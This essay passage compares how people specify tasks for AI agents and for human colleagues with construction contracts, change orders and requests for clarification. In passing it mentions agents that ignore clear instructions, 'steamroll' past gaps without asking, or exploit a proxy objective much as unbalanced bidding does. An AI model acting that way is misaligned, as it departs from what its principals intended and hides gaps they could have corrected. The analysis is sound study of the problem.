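*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals at Google, all experienced users of AI tools, to each choose a project that would take a few months and specify it twice, once for a new colleague and once for an AI system. They had 20 minutes for each version.

The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. The study compares the colleague's version to a compass, because it gave a general direction and left the route open, and the AI's version to railway tracks. The colleague's version typically explained why the project mattered, described an ideal outcome and invited ideas. In the AI's version, all 16 participants prescribed particular outputs, eight specified which sources to use, and seven set rules for when the AI should stop and check in.

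One participant, who was planning a major home renovation, gave the AI a list of sources, including the city's building and planning departments and social media posts. He would have given a person only the first two paragraphs of his instructions. He said of human experts, "I hired them because they know where to go." Another participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that needed a lot of maintenance, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simpler.

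These participants trusted people, but not AI, to fill gaps in their instructions. Building owners, however, give exhaustive instructions to the people they hire, roughly as the participants did with AI. The level of detail may therefore depend less on whether the recipient is a human or a machine than on the recipient's relationship with the writer. A colleague shares a history with the writer and wants the project to succeed, while a contractor that won a job on price has agreed to supply what the documents require and little more.

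An owner may fear that the contractor will see a gap and profit from it, but the participants feared that the AI would miss a gap and, as one of them put it, "just steamroll right ahead". More detail helps with both problems, but the building records suggest that it won't cover every gap. The rules for checking in may be more useful than extra detail, because they can expose gaps that the writer didn't think of.

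Nobody carried out the instructions, so the study doesn't show that the longer versions would have produced better work or that an AI needed them. It measures what people believed about AI when the latest models included Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for step-by-step instructions to fade as models get better at inferring intentions. The 20-minute limit also kept the documents short, but 346 words is still very little for several months of work by the standards of construction, where one door can need entries in several documents.

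### What carries over to agents

An agent that follows its instructions perfectly will sometimes produce the wrong thing because the instructions left something out. The building records support this conclusion, and the experiments with agents support it more directly. Change orders can't show how often agents ignore clear instructions, but Tang and colleagues found that this is common.

Longer instructions aren't always safer. According to the O'Reilly essay, an agent that receives old plans and outdated examples along with the current request may try to follow all of them. A builder has the same problem when the drawings show a steel door and the specifications call for timber. Adding text can fill gaps but also create contradictions, so somebody has to delete what no longer applies.

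The construction evidence supports giving agents a quick way to ask questions of someone who can answer them, and expecting agents to report obvious contradictions before they start. American courts' rule on obvious contradictions rests on the reasoning that a question could have prevented the loss. That reasoning also applies to an agent, even though nobody can fine it.

We can't infer from the evidence how often an agent should ask questions. Builders send some RFIs to protect themselves or to prepare a claim, so their rate is no guide. The gap between 46% pushback and 3% clarification doesn't show how much more often Claude Code should ask either, because much of the pushback is about bugs and ignored instructions, which a question would not have prevented. The rule that weighs the likelihood and harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking is a better guide, but only for gaps the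 agent has noticed. Limiting the agent's access is more reliable for restrictions it has no reason to suspect. For example, an agent that can't open a password file can't expose its contents, even if the user forgot to prohibit it.

The construction evidence supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's view that incomplete objectives are normal. Even professional specification writers leave things out, and some of those omissions are sensible. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that an incomplete goal leads to disaster, because builders don't usually leave out everything that is missing from the drawings.

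Unbalanced bidding is the closest thing in construction to exploiting a proxy objective, because it raises a builder's profit without raising the total bid that the state compares. California's builders passed up most of that gain, probably because they risked rejection or a heavy loss. An AI system doesn't automatically face either risk, so the paving data are weak evidence about how a system that strongly pursues a measurable goal would behave.

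### Why 65% is not a failure rate

Of the Indiana contracts, 65% had a change order, which often means that somebody found a gap and the parties agreed on what to do about it. A change order isn't a failed job, so the figure doesn't imply that agents will fail on 65% of their tasks.

Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks, and every task has one gap in its instructions. One agent infers the right answer in 60 tasks, asks about 30 and guesses wrong on 10. The other infers the same 60 and guesses wrong on the remaining 40 without asking. If every question leads to a written amendment, the first agent has 30 amendments and the second has none. Ranking them by fewest amendments would put the second agent first, even though it fails four times as often.

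Counting only the change orders caused by oversights would still leave out every gap that builders filled without paperwork or that nobody found.

The percentage of contracts that need a change also depends on the size of each contract. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with an independent 10% chance of needing a change. If one contract covers the whole project, the chance that it needs at least one change is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If each part had its own contract, only 10% of the contracts would be expected to need a change. The average Indiana contract was worth about $2 million, which doesn't correspond to any obvious number of agent tasks.
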